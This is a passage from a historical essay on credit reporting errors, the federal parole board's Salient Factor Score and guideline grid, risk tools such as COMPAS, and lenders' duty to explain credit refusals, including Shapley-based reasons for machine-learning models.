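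The FTC's *Opinion of the Commission* (1980) describes how auditors at the company sampled reports from each branch and counted how many contained "declinable" information, which might lead an insurer to refuse a customer, or "protective" information, which might lead it to charge more. The company then ranked the branches in thirds, and a manager's bonus depended partly on the audits. One manager told his staff that nobody would get a raise until everyone had met the target for declinable reports. The company put a supervisor at another branch on probation because his unit's figure was too low.

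The rankings were also statistically unsound. The company did not dispute that its samples were too small to compare branches, or that honest results would differ from place to place. If the auditors read 50 reports from every branch, and 8 percent of applicants everywhere had a serious mark against them, the average branch would show four such applicants. By chance alone, more than a fifth of branches would show two or fewer, and about another fifth would show six or more. A manager might rank in the bottom third only because of an unlucky sample.

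Some managers responded by changing the wording of reports. One urged staff to leave out phrases such as "it is believed". A regional vice president complained that employees had weakened their findings by adding that a drunk-driving incident was the only one known, or that the person had since stopped drinking. A former investigator testified that he made heavy drinkers sound a little worse than they were, and invented a figure when neighbours could not say how often someone drank.

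The FTC ordered Equifax to stop ranking branches by the adverse information they reported and to stop rewarding or punishing employees for it. It argued that this pressure made the company's procedure unreasonable, even if no one could point to a false report. In *Equifax Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), the 11th Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside that part of the order. The FTC had heard 317 witnesses, and its own judge had found no report in which an employee had falsified adverse information. The court observed that the mistakes found tended to favour the applicant. Equifax also dismissed employees it caught inventing facts.

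The court had a reasonable point about the evidence, and the FTC's *Initial Decision* (1980) offers a likely explanation for it. The judge who heard the witnesses found that investigators talked among themselves about faking sources and other shortcuts, and some called the workload virtually impossible. But they generally did not fake sources when they had found something unfavourable. If so, the shortcuts mostly produced clean reports on people nobody had properly investigated. But exaggeration of the kind the former investigator described would be very hard to prove years later, because it would mean asking the same neighbours what they had said about someone's drinking.

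Equifax did not appeal against the FTC's other findings. It had stopped counting adverse information in its audits by 1976, while the hearings were still going on, so the investigation may have ended that practice even though the order did not. The FTC still needed eight years to get a final answer about one practice at one company, and by then the system in question no longer existed.

### Later repairs

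Mistakes in credit files often started with the lender. In 1995 the journalist Simson Garfinkel and his wife ordered her reports from the three national bureaus before buying a house. They found five harmful entries that they believed were wrong, and all five appeared in all three reports. One showed late student loan payments from a period when she was in graduate school and should not have had to pay. The loan company had not known that she was a student, and correcting one bureau's copy would not have corrected the loan company's records.

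In 1996, Congress extended the Act to lenders and other suppliers of information. It also gave bureaus 30 days to investigate a dispute and required them to send the person written results within five days of finishing. Bureaus could no longer freely restore deleted items. The FTC's *Notices of Rights and Duties* explains that, from September 1997, bureaus had to send consumers a summary of their rights with each file and notify lenders and suppliers of their duties.

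The 1996 law also barred states from setting their own rules on certain subjects, including the time allowed for disputes and the duties of suppliers. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2003) covers the debate over renewing that restriction, which was due to expire at the start of 2004. Representative Bernie Sanders told the committee that reports and scores from all three bureaus could cost $66, and that most people learned of errors only when a lender turned them down. Six states already required free reports. In 2003 Congress kept the national rules but gave everyone the right to a free report from each national bureau every year. It also added fraud alerts and a right to block entries created by identity thieves.

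This change mattered because, under the 1970 Act, people usually learned of their files from a refusal, when the damage was done. A free yearly report let them check beforehand. Robert Smith of *Privacy Journal* had urged this in the 1990s, when he suggested that Equifax mail a report to everyone in the country. The company's chief executive replied that anyone refused credit could already see their file free.

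Keeping strangers out of credit files proved harder than letting people see their own. In 2006 the data broker ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million in compensation after a breach affecting 163,000 people (FTC, 2020). The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had no reasonable procedures for checking who its customers were, the same weakness CBS had exposed with a rented mailbox in 1969.

### Counting the errors

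For two decades after 1970, credit bureaus and their critics each cited the error rates that supported their position. A 1991 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, paid for by the bureaus' trade association, found errors that mattered to a credit decision in fewer than 1 percent of files. The same year James Williams, who worked for a mortgage reporting firm, found errors in 43 percent of 1,500 reports. Williams's sample was not random and he counted trivial mistakes such as a wrong address, while the Arthur Andersen figure left out errors that had not affected a decision. Neither study measured how many people had a false entry that lowered their credit standing.

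The 2003 law ordered the FTC to study how accurate credit reports were. In its main study, published in 2013, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with a trained helper. Those who found a possible error that might affect their credit disputed it through the normal process, and Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, recalculated their scores after any correction.

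About a quarter of the participants found something worth disputing. The bureaus changed at least one report for about a fifth of all participants, or roughly four out of five of those who disputed an item. About 13 percent of participants saw their score change. The change was more than 25 points for about one in 20 participants and more than 100 points for one in 250.

About one person in five had an error in a report from at least one of the three bureaus, but the share of reports with errors was lower. It lay between 7 percent, if nobody had an error at more than one bureau, and 21 percent, if every error appeared at all three. A lender who checked a single bureau would therefore find errors less often than the one-in-five figure suggests.

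The study could have undercounted or overcounted errors. Some participants may not have noticed a mistake, particularly one that helped them, and a bureau may have deleted a correct item because the lender failed to confirm it in time. Still, it is the best evidence available. One in 20 of the 190 million people with credit files in 2003 is about 9.5 million people whose scores would move by more than 25 points. That is far more than the million people Proxmire had worried about, even though his figure counted any inaccuracy and this one leaves out the small ones.

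### A national market and weak duties

The industry defends the Act by pointing to the speed of lending and the reach of credit reporting. Howard Beales, an FTC official, told the 2003 hearing that a buyer could walk into an unfamiliar car dealer and drive away the same day with a five-figure loan. Lenders supplied data on about 1.5 billion accounts voluntarily and without pay. Beales credited uniform federal rules with helping to make this possible. Strict liability for every mistake might have led some lenders to stop reporting, which would have hurt people with good records by hiding those records from other lenders.

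The timing weakens part of this argument. Consumer debt grew about twentyfold between 1945 and 1969, and the bureaus began to computerize in 1965, before any federal law existed. National rules may have made later growth easier, but nobody has shown how the market would have developed under separate state laws. Sanders thought the states should be free to experiment with stronger protections, and the free yearly report supports his view, since six states required it before Congress did.

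The libertarian Cato Institute argues that the Act froze the industry by replacing the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. It says lawsuits could have pushed the bureaus toward better service and new ideas. Judges began developing such rules in 1851, but by 1882 they had largely settled on protecting reports sent in confidence. People who could not see their files could hardly bring the cases that might have changed this. Cato's argument is stronger for the years after 1970, because people who had finally seen their files could no longer bring ordinary negligence suits over them.

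The bureaus had little reason to look for errors. Lenders paid for the reports, and the appeals court remarked in 1982 that their main concern was to receive all the adverse information available. Lenders had more to lose from a missing debt, which could lose them the whole loan, than from a false one, which might lose them one good borrower. The Act relied on people to correct this bias by checking their own files.

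Disputing errors worked for those who did it. Participants in the FTC's study usually got a correction, which no prisoner in Illinois and few merchants of the 1880s could have obtained. But the study also showed that many mistakes had survived four decades of dispute rights until someone went through the file with each person. Nobody had measured the files' accuracy before 1970, so it is unknown whether they improved. Insurance departments had been recalculating company reserves since the 1850s, but no official regularly inspected the credit bureaus until 2012, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created two years earlier, began examining the largest ones.

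## The federal parole score and its written guidelines, 1972–1987

In 1970 Congress gave people denied credit the right to learn which credit bureau had reported on them, but the United States Board of Parole still gave prisoners no reasons when it denied them parole. By 1974 the board was disclosing more than Congress had required of lenders. It published a grid of the prison terms it usually set, told prisoners their score on each item of a risk scale, and explained refusals in writing. Congress abolished parole for new federal offences in 1984, but federal judges still use a sentencing grid derived from the board's.

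### A policy nobody had written down

Federal law allowed parole for prisoners who would probably obey the law and whose release was compatible with the welfare of society. Gottlieb's *Federal Parole and Federal Sentencing* (1982) reports that, to apply this vague test, an examiner interviewed the prisoner briefly, with no lawyer present, and sent a recommendation to Washington, where parole board members voted and announced the result without explanation. A 1971 booklet told prisoners that a factor that mattered in one case might play no part in another. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1969 that the board's performance was "about as low in quality as anything" he had seen in the federal government. A survey completed in 1972 found that 40 states also gave no reasons for parole decisions.

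The board could hardly explain its policy, because it did not know what the policy was. Its chairman, Maurice Sigler, said in a 1973 speech that parole boards recited long lists of factors, but "most often we do not even know what factors they are". In 1969 the board had asked for a research grant to find out what its policy was. Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins directed the study, and Peter Hoffman, who became the board's first research director, worked on it.

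In *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues described asking board members to rate real cases for the seriousness of the offence, the prisoner's chances on parole, and his discipline and progress in prison. The first two ratings predicted fairly accurately how long the board would make a prisoner wait for a review. At the review, the decision depended largely on his conduct in prison. The researchers then used the board's decisions over the previous two years to find the customary term for each combination of seriousness and risk.

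Because the grid was drawn from the board's past decisions, it preserved the board's existing practice, good or bad. Gottfredson and his colleagues claimed that the grid was fair, meaning that it treated similar prisoners similarly, but not that it was just, which would require a standard outside the system. Sigler hoped that once the board had written down the weight of each factor, people could argue about the weights.

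Decision-makers had not asked for a risk score. In a survey, federal board members ranked statistical prediction 68th in importance among 101 kinds of information. But when the researchers gave participants at a national conference the same case summaries with different risk scores, the average time they would have held the prisoners changed. Illinois had used scores for decades without a test of this kind.

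### Nine items, eleven points

In *Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Hoffman and Beck explain how they built the Salient Factor Score, the risk scale for the new grid. They sampled people who had left federal prisons in 1970, used 902 cases to build the score and set aside 1,581 to validate it. They counted an outcome as favourable if, for two years, the person received no new sentence of 60 days or more, did not return to prison for breaking parole rules, and had no outstanding warrant for absconding.

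The researchers chose nine of 66 possible predictors. They used a slightly modified version of Burgess's method of adding points, partly because examiners could do the sum by hand with few mistakes. The percentages below come from the 902 cases and are listed, for each item, from the group with the most points to the group with none.

| Item | Points | Favourable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions: none / one or two / three or more | 2 / 1 / 0 | 88.5% / 72.5% / 60.1% |
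| Prior incarcerations: none / one or two / three or more | 2 / 1 / 0 | 80.9% / 66.4% / 56.6% |
| First commitment at 18 or older | 1 / 0 | 71.0% / 56.6% |
| Current offence did not involve car theft | 1 / 0 | 72.9% / 52.6% |
| Parole never revoked | 1 / 0 | 73.4% / 52.3% |
| No history of opiate or barbiturate use | 1 / 0 | 70.0% / 54.4% |
| Finished high school or equivalent | 1 / 0 | 72.8% / 64.2% |
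| Six months' work or full-time school in last two years at liberty | 1 / 0 | 72.2% / 60.9% |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | 1 / 0 | 82.5% / 62.9% |

Hoffman and Beck left out prior arrests that had not led to a conviction, although these also predicted outcomes, because they thought it unethical to use them in deciding an individual's parole. An arrest without a conviction shows only that the police suspected someone. Hoffman and Beck also left out escapes from prison, which were too rare to be useful, and the longest job a person had held, which overlapped with recent employment.

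The board grouped the scores into four bands.

| Score | Band | Construction sample | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Poor | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| 4–5 | Fair | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| 6–8 | Good | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| 9–11 | Very good | 93.0% | 91.2% |

The order held in the new cases, but the correlation between score and outcome shrank from 0.318 to 0.277. The score therefore accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes, roughly half as much as the juvenile scale from Phoenix. It barely helped predict who would fail. A forecast that all 1,581 people would succeed would have been wrong about 454 of them. Most people failed only at a score of zero, which just four people had, so using the score would have cut the mistakes to 452. The board instead used the score to decide how much longer a riskier group should stay in prison.

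### The grid

The board tried the guidelines at five institutions in the Northeast from October 1972 and extended them to the whole federal system at the end of 1973. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) reprints the 1975 version for adults, which listed how many months a prisoner would customarily serve if he behaved well.

| Offence severity, with an example | Very good | Good | Fair | Poor |
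|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: minor theft | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate: forgery under $1,000 | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
| Moderate: theft of one car | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High: organized car theft | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high: robbery | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

A sixth category, for crimes such as kidnapping, had no ranges because cases were few and varied too much.

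Suppose a prisoner forged cheques worth $10,000, a moderate offence. He has two earlier convictions and one earlier prison term, which began when he was 19, and he once had his parole revoked. He has never used heroin, left school at 16, worked for eight months in the two years before his arrest and plans to live with his brother. He earns one point each for his convictions, his prison term, his age at first commitment, the absence of car theft, the absence of drug use and his job. These six points give him a range of 16 to 20 months. A high school certificate would have earned him a seventh point but left his range unchanged, since the "good" band runs from six to eight. If his file wrongly showed a third conviction, he would drop to five points and a range of 20 to 24 months.

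Hoffman prints a sample notice for a forger with the same score. It lists his severity rating, his score with a breakdown by item, his range and the 12 months he had served. The board found no reason to depart from the range and set a review in six months, when he would have served 18. Our invented prisoner could have found the false conviction on such a notice, but no Illinois prisoner had that chance.

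Examiners could override the rules in two ways. If a panel thought the score was wrong about someone's risk, it could substitute its own estimate, with a written explanation. It could also set a term outside the range if it stated its reasons and another examiner approved. In the first half of 1975 panels went below the range in 8.7 percent of 5,993 first hearings and above it in 7.5 percent. They cited illness or exceptional progress in prison for shorter terms, and aggravated offences or misconduct for longer ones.

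These figures overstate how binding the guidelines were, because Hoffman counted a decision as within the range whenever the sentence itself dictated the release date. By Gottlieb's figures for 1979–80, the commission could apply the guidelines in only 73 percent of cases, and it departed from them in about 17 percent of all cases. Examiners therefore departed from the guidelines in about 24 percent of the cases where they had a choice.

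Written reasons could also be poor. Hoffman's second sample notice concerns a man who stole several cars. The number of thefts had raised his offence to "high", and he had already lost a point on the score for car theft. The board then held him beyond his range, partly because the offence belonged to a large, continuing conspiracy. This came close to counting the same thefts a third time.

### The 1976 Act and the revisions

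Congress wrote the experiment into law in the Parole Commission and Reorganization Act of 1976. According to Hoffman's history of the agency, the Act turned the board into the U.S. Parole Commission and required it to have explicit guidelines, give written reasons for refusing parole and show "good cause" for any decision outside the guideline range. Prisoners could examine most of their files before the hearing, bring a representative and appeal twice.

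From September 1977 the commission heard most prisoners within 120 days of their arrival and gave them a presumptive release date, which they would keep if they behaved. This removed much of the uncertainty of an indeterminate sentence but left prisoners little chance to earn an earlier release. Under 1979 rules, a prisoner with a guideline range of 43 to 48 months could take at most five months off through outstanding work in prison programmes.

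Because the guidelines were published, outsiders could criticize specific provisions. In 1978 the commission sent proposed changes to more than 1,000 people and held hearings in three cities and two prisons, where the 69 witnesses included judges, defence lawyers and prisoners. It then moved some offences to other severity levels and defined others more precisely.

The commission also revised the score. *Salient Factor Score* (Hoffman and Adelberg, 1980) describes a seven-item version that took effect in April 1977 and no longer counted schooling or plans to live with a family. The version of August 1981 had six items worth a total of ten points. It dropped employment and considered whether a person had recently spent time out of confinement and whether he was on probation, on parole or an escapee at the time of the offence. *Screening for Risk* (Hoffman, 1983) compared this version with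 its predecessor on ethical grounds as well as accuracy. The commission found that the two predicted equally well, so it could measure no loss of accuracy from dropping employment.

The score kept its predictive power for longer than the Illinois tables did. Among people released in 1970, 51 percent in the lowest band and 91 percent in the highest avoided arrest for a year. Gottlieb gives figures of 56 and 92 percent for those released in 1976. The 1981 version still separated high-risk from low-risk prisoners released in 1987.

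### Thirty cases and thirty-five examiners

The guidelines were meant to produce similar decisions in similar cases, but the best test of whether they did had discouraging results. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gave the same 30 cases to 35 hearing examiners. Gottlieb reports that the examiners all agreed on the score in only one case. In all but one case, their severity ratings were spread across two to five levels, and in 28 cases their disagreements changed the recommended release date by more than a year. The commission's own researchers had judged that examiners made errors in about a fifth of cases, and thought most of those errors would not have changed the date.

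GAO's *Federal Parole Practices* (1982) blamed unclear guidelines and the lack of a training programme for examiners. According to GAO, the commission later clarified the guidelines as recommended. The auditors tested the system of the early 1980s, so their result cannot show whether examiners were more or less consistent than the old board.

Bad information was a deeper problem. Examiners averaged twelve hearings a day and relied mainly on the report that a probation officer had written for the sentencing judge. GAO found that 42 percent of these reports lacked the detail needed to rate the offence or score the prisoner. A prisoner could dispute an entry, but he was usually far from the place of trial and could call no witnesses. In about two-thirds of cases in 1980, he had nobody to represent him. Gottlieb, whose students represented prisoners at these hearings, describes a man whose fraud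 a prosecutor had estimated at more than $1 million. The man could not get the trial transcript and had to rely on newspaper stories. The commission accepted the prosecutor's estimate and put him in one of its two highest severity categories.

The commission was also inconsistent about unproved accusations. It kept arrests without convictions out of the score, yet examiners rating the severity of an offence could count charges that prosecutors had dropped, and even allegations that had never led to a charge. A man who had apparently robbed a bank but pleaded guilty to larceny could be held as long as a convicted robber. The commission wanted to keep plea bargains from producing unequal terms for the same conduct. But prosecutors may accept a lesser plea because the evidence for the greater charge is weak, and in those cases the commission was punishing a man for something the government might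 have failed to prove.

### Race and the items on the scale

The score did not include race. Gottfredson and his colleagues predicted that a board that ignored race and weighed risk, seriousness of the offense and prison conduct would be unlikely to face accusations of racial bias. That was too hopeful, because other items can act as proxies for race. Schooling, steady work and a juvenile record all reflect the schools, employers and police a person grew up around.

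Hoffman and Beck did not break their results down by race, so their tables cannot show whether black prisoners scored lower on average, or whether a given score meant the same risk for black and white prisoners. By 1981 the revisions had removed the most obvious social proxies, but the score still used the criminal record, which may partly measure how closely the police watch a neighbourhood, as Gottfredson and Snyder objected in the case of the Phoenix youths.

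### More time for a forecast

Under the 1975 grid, a robber in the lowest score band would customarily serve 55 to 65 months, and one in the highest band 26 to 36. The score alone accounted for the 29-month difference. Yet 55 percent of the lowest band in the validation sample had favourable outcomes. If robbers resembled the rest of the band, most of those who served the extra time would have stayed out of serious trouble without it.

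Hoffman and Beck conceded that the score describes groups, and compared it to a forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain, which helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. But a person who carries an umbrella on a dry day is only slightly inconvenienced by their own decision, while a prisoner suffers for the board's mistake. Hoffman and Beck also argued that over thousands of decisions the fairest policy is the one with the fewest errors. That would be a good argument if the score had greatly reduced errors, but when it was used simply to predict success or failure, it avoided two errors out of 454.

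A better defence is that the old board made predictions too. It held people longer when it thought them dangerous, without evidence that its hunches were right. One could also justify longer terms for people with criminal records without any forecast, by arguing that repeat offenders deserve more punishment. That argument covers earlier convictions but not leaving school early or having no spouse to live with. The commission's later versions of the score fit this argument better than the first did, but people still lost a point on the 1981 score if they had been dependent on heroin.

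### Why Congress abolished federal parole

The guidelines weakened the case for having a parole commission. Parole had rested on the idea that experts could watch a prisoner and recognize when he had reformed. The new system used facts that were nearly all available on the day of sentencing, so critics asked why a judge, who unlike the commission could hear witnesses, could not apply it.

The commission tried to even out prison terms, but it did not control the roughly 70 percent of federal sentences that were probation or terms of a year or less. Some judges who disagreed with its ranges also worked around it by imposing shorter sentences, or by reducing a sentence after seeing the release date it had set.

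The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for judges. The guidelines apply to offences committed on or after November 1, 1987. Prisoners sentenced under them serve a fixed term, reduced by about 15 percent for good behaviour, and have no parole hearing. Congress meant to close the Parole Commission five years later, but ending parole for people sentenced under the old law would have raised a serious constitutional problem, so Congress kept extending the agency.

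Hoffman attributes much of the decision to adopt sentencing guidelines to the success of the parole guidelines. The sentencing guidelines kept a grid of offence against offender's record, but replaced the Salient Factor Score with a criminal history category. Judges had to give reasons for departing from a range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (2005) called the old score accurate and reliable, and tested whether the criminal history category would predict better if it took account of age and first offences.

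Before the Act passed, Gottlieb had warned that moving the grid from parole to sentencing would strengthen prosecutors. If the charge largely determines the sentence, the prosecutor who chooses the charge gains much of the power the judge loses. The Parole Commission had at least tried to consider the actual offense rather than only the plea-bargained charge, but this meant relying on unproved facts.

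The written reasons were the most durable part of the reform. They let a prisoner see which facts had counted against him, and they gave auditors a rule to check examiners against. They helped much less when a prisoner disputed a fact, because he still had to disprove an official report from inside a prison.

### Loomis, COMPAS and after

People rated by later risk tools often learned less about how their scores were calculated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that several states adopted, estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's record and answers to a questionnaire. Its owner, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. A Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula he could not inspect, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court allowed judges to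 consider such scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, about 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

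Both could be right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 300 of 1,000 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of those who reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. It flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who did not reoffend. It flags 300 in the second, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 percent of those who did not reoffend. Researchers proved in 2016 that no imperfect score can equalize all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

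By 2025 the European Union had banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, while in the United States a score again affected when federal prisoners got out. The First Step Act of 2018 lets many prisoners in the lower risk groups use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. The Act requires the score to be revalidated every year. The score includes conduct and programmes in prison, so prisoners can improve it.

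## Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons, from 1974

While the federal parole board was starting to explain its decisions, Congress imposed a similar duty on lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex or marital status, and a 1976 amendment gave refused applicants a right to the specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act had only required lenders to name the credit bureau whose report contributed to a refusal. By the 1970s many large lenders scored applicants by points, so the reasons for a refusal were items on a scorecard, and someone had to decide which items to name.

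### From Durand to the scorecard

In 1941 David Durand, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, compared about 7,200 good and bad instalment loans from 37 lenders. Using a statistical technique that R. A. Fisher had applied five years earlier to tell species of iris apart, he produced a points formula with a pass mark of 1.25. A man of 30 would get 0.10 points for his age, 0.45 for a bank account, 0.16 for an ordinary occupation, 0.18 for three years in his job and 0.08 for two years at his address. He would fail with a total of 0.97. A woman who gave the same answers would pass with 1.37, because the formula gave women an extra 0.40.

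William Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair, Isaac in California in 1956 and sold their first scorecard to a finance company two years later. Their customers built scores from the records of their own past borrowers, and a clerk could add up the points from an application form. The general-purpose FICO score, which uses only a credit bureau's file, followed in 1989.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes how a conventional scorecard assigns its points. Each answer gets a weight of evidence, which compares how common the answer is among borrowers who repaid with how common it is among those who did not:

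weight of evidence = ln(share of good borrowers ÷ share of bad borrowers)

If 20 percent of good borrowers and 50 percent of bad ones had used most of their card limits, the weight is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The lender multiplies this weight by a coefficient fitted to all the items together, so that overlapping items are not fully counted twice, and then converts the result into points.

These data have the same gap as the parole tables. A lender sees whether its borrowers repaid but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

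### The Act, the age exception and the test of soundness

Congress passed the 1974 Act in response to lenders who refused cards to married women in their own names or ignored a wife's earnings when a couple applied for a mortgage, and scoring had little to do with it. The Act's ban on sex discrimination applied in both directions, so a lender could no longer refuse a woman because of her sex or give her Durand's 0.40 points for it.

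In 1976 Congress rewrote the Act and added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights to the forbidden grounds. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011.

Age got an exception. Credit scores tend to rise with age, so a complete ban would have taken points away from many of the older people whom Congress wanted to protect. The Act therefore lets a lender score age if its system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), the republished version of the rules, this means that the lender must:

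- build the system by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period
- develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods
- revalidate it periodically and adjust it when it stops predicting well.

A scorecard must also give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as it gives anyone younger. For example, it may give 10 points to people under 30 and 25 to those aged 30 to 61, but it must then give at least 25 to everyone older.

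This test was an advance, since Illinois had used its parole tables for years without any duty to check them. But the penalty for failing it is mild. The rules treat an unsound scoring system like a loan officer's judgment, so the lender can no longer score age but can keep using everything else. No official has to approve a scorecard in advance, and the rules set no fixed interval for revalidation.

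Lenders must keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information they used and the notices they sent. This lets an examiner or an applicant's lawyer compare the stated reasons with the file.

### The Senate debates

The Senate committee that reported the 1976 amendments expected that if lenders had to give reasons, applicants would learn what was wrong with their credit standing and could correct lenders who had acted on bad information.

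In 1979, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan proposed to stop lenders from scoring people by where they lived. He objected to refusing someone credit because of how the neighbours had paid their bills. William Fair testified that lenders should be free to use anything that predicted repayment. When Levin asked whether that included race, Fair said it did. Noel Capon, a marketing professor who reported the exchange in 1982, sided with Levin and thought lenders should use only traits with an understandable connection to paying debts.

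Fair's position was consistent. Dropping a factor that predicts well means refusing some people who would have repaid and lending to some who will not. But the same argument also counted against the list of forbidden grounds that Congress had just passed, and Fair had no answer for applicants who repay reliably but live among people who don't. Levin's bill failed. Regulation B let lenders keep odd factors as long as they disclosed them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official guide to the notice rule, gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it decided the case, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

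### One refusal, three sets of reasons

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of a completed application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender can include its reasons in a refusal or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. In this respect the duty is much stronger than Massachusetts's 1884 requirement for insurers' physicians, which prescribed a certificate with the same wording for every applicant.

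The guide sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. For scoring systems, it describes two ways to choose them. A lender can pick the items on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who just passed or for all applicants. Any other method must give substantially similar results. The simplest alternative compares the applicant's score on each item with the maximum possible, so it needs no data about other applicants.

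On an invented scorecard with four items and a pass mark of 150, an applicant scores 100. The numbers in brackets show how far she falls short of each comparison.

| Item | Her points | Maximum | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 75 (35) | 65 (25) | 51 (11) |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 65 (40) | 44 (19) | 43 (18) |
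| Age of oldest account | 25 | 80 (55) | 36 (11) | 29 (4) |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 40 (30) | 31 (21) | 29 (19) |
| Total | 100 | 260 (160) | 176 (76) | 152 (52) |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it measures her against the maximum, the reasons are the age of her oldest account and how much of her card limits she uses. If it measures her against all applicants, they are late payments and recent applications, so this notice shares no reasons with the first. If it measures her against applicants who just passed, they are recent applications and how much of her card limits she uses.

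Comparing her score with the maximum gives so much weight to the age of her account because hardly anybody gets all 80 points for it. Most successful applicants lose nearly as many points on it as she does, so it does little to explain why she failed. A lender would struggle to show that this method produced results similar to those of the official ones. But the two official methods also differ on one of her two reasons, and a notice based on either would be lawful.

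The choice affects what she can do next. If she paid off her cards and stopped applying for credit for a while, she could gain up to 70 points and pass with 170. A notice based on the maximum would instead point her to her card balances and the age of her account. Paying off the cards would bring her only to 140, and the account would take many years to age.

A lender that refuses credit need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so the notice may list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The lender also need not give the pass mark or the points lost on each item, though the federal parole board's notices in effect gave prisoners both. The lender cannot copy the "key factors" that come with a credit bureau's score, because those explain the score and the Act requires the reasons for the refusal. Lenders that combine a score with a loan officer's judgment must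 take the reasons from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if a middling score sent the case to the officer.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, published in 2019, compares such notices with counterfactual explanations, a more exact kind that identifies a change that would have led to approval. The invented applicant would be told, for example, "you would have passed if you had paid off your cards and made no recent applications". This is more useful than a list of factors, but it assumes that the lender will not change its scorecard before she reapplies, and that following the advice will not harm her in other ways. Paying off her cards with her savings might leave her unable to pay the rent.

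### Models that have no points

A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of items in ways that nobody can write as a list of points. The effect of a late payment may depend on the applicant's debts, the age of the account and many other items, so a lender can't find the reasons for a decision just by looking at the model.

A common solution comes from game theory. Shapley values divide a total among several contributors by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. Suppose a model gives a typical approved applicant a 10 percent chance of default. Changing only card use to match a refused applicant raises it to 15 percent, changing only late payments raises it to 20, and changing both raises it to 40. Card use adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, and late payments add 10 or 25:

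card use = (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5
late payments = (10 + 25) ÷ 2 = 17.5

The two shares add up to the full 30-point gap, and the lender would give late payments as the main reason. On an ordinary scorecard, the same calculation is just subtracting one set of points from another.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies this method to a model that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25 percent. For one applicant, at 29.4 percent, the age of their credit accounted for about 59 percent of the gap from an approved reference case, and recent inquiries for about 31 percent. For another, at 85.8 percent, the main reasons were the age of credit and overdue accounts. The method can therefore give different people different reasons, as the law requires, but those reasons depend on the reference case. *Conditional Weight of Evidence*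 notes that an item may take many points off an applicant's score yet add little information about default once the lender knows the other items, so a notice that is faithful to the model may still mislead an applicant about what makes a borrower risky.

Researchers also disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful to a model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, measures whether the named factors alone would produce the same result, and another, comprehensiveness, measures whether removing them changes the result.

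Suppose a model refuses anyone with either late payments or heavy card use, and an applicant has both. A notice that lists only late payments passes the test of sufficiency, because late payments alone would lead to refusal, but it fails the test of comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant without them. An applicant who clears those debts and applies again will be refused again for heavy card use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should decide which test applies. They examined a US bank's procedure for choosing reasons and found that the notice rules justified some of its choices and left others open. If applicants are supposed to use the notice to improve their chances, comprehensiveness seems the more important test.

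In a May 2022 circular on these models, the CFPB stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, it added that lenders could not just tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

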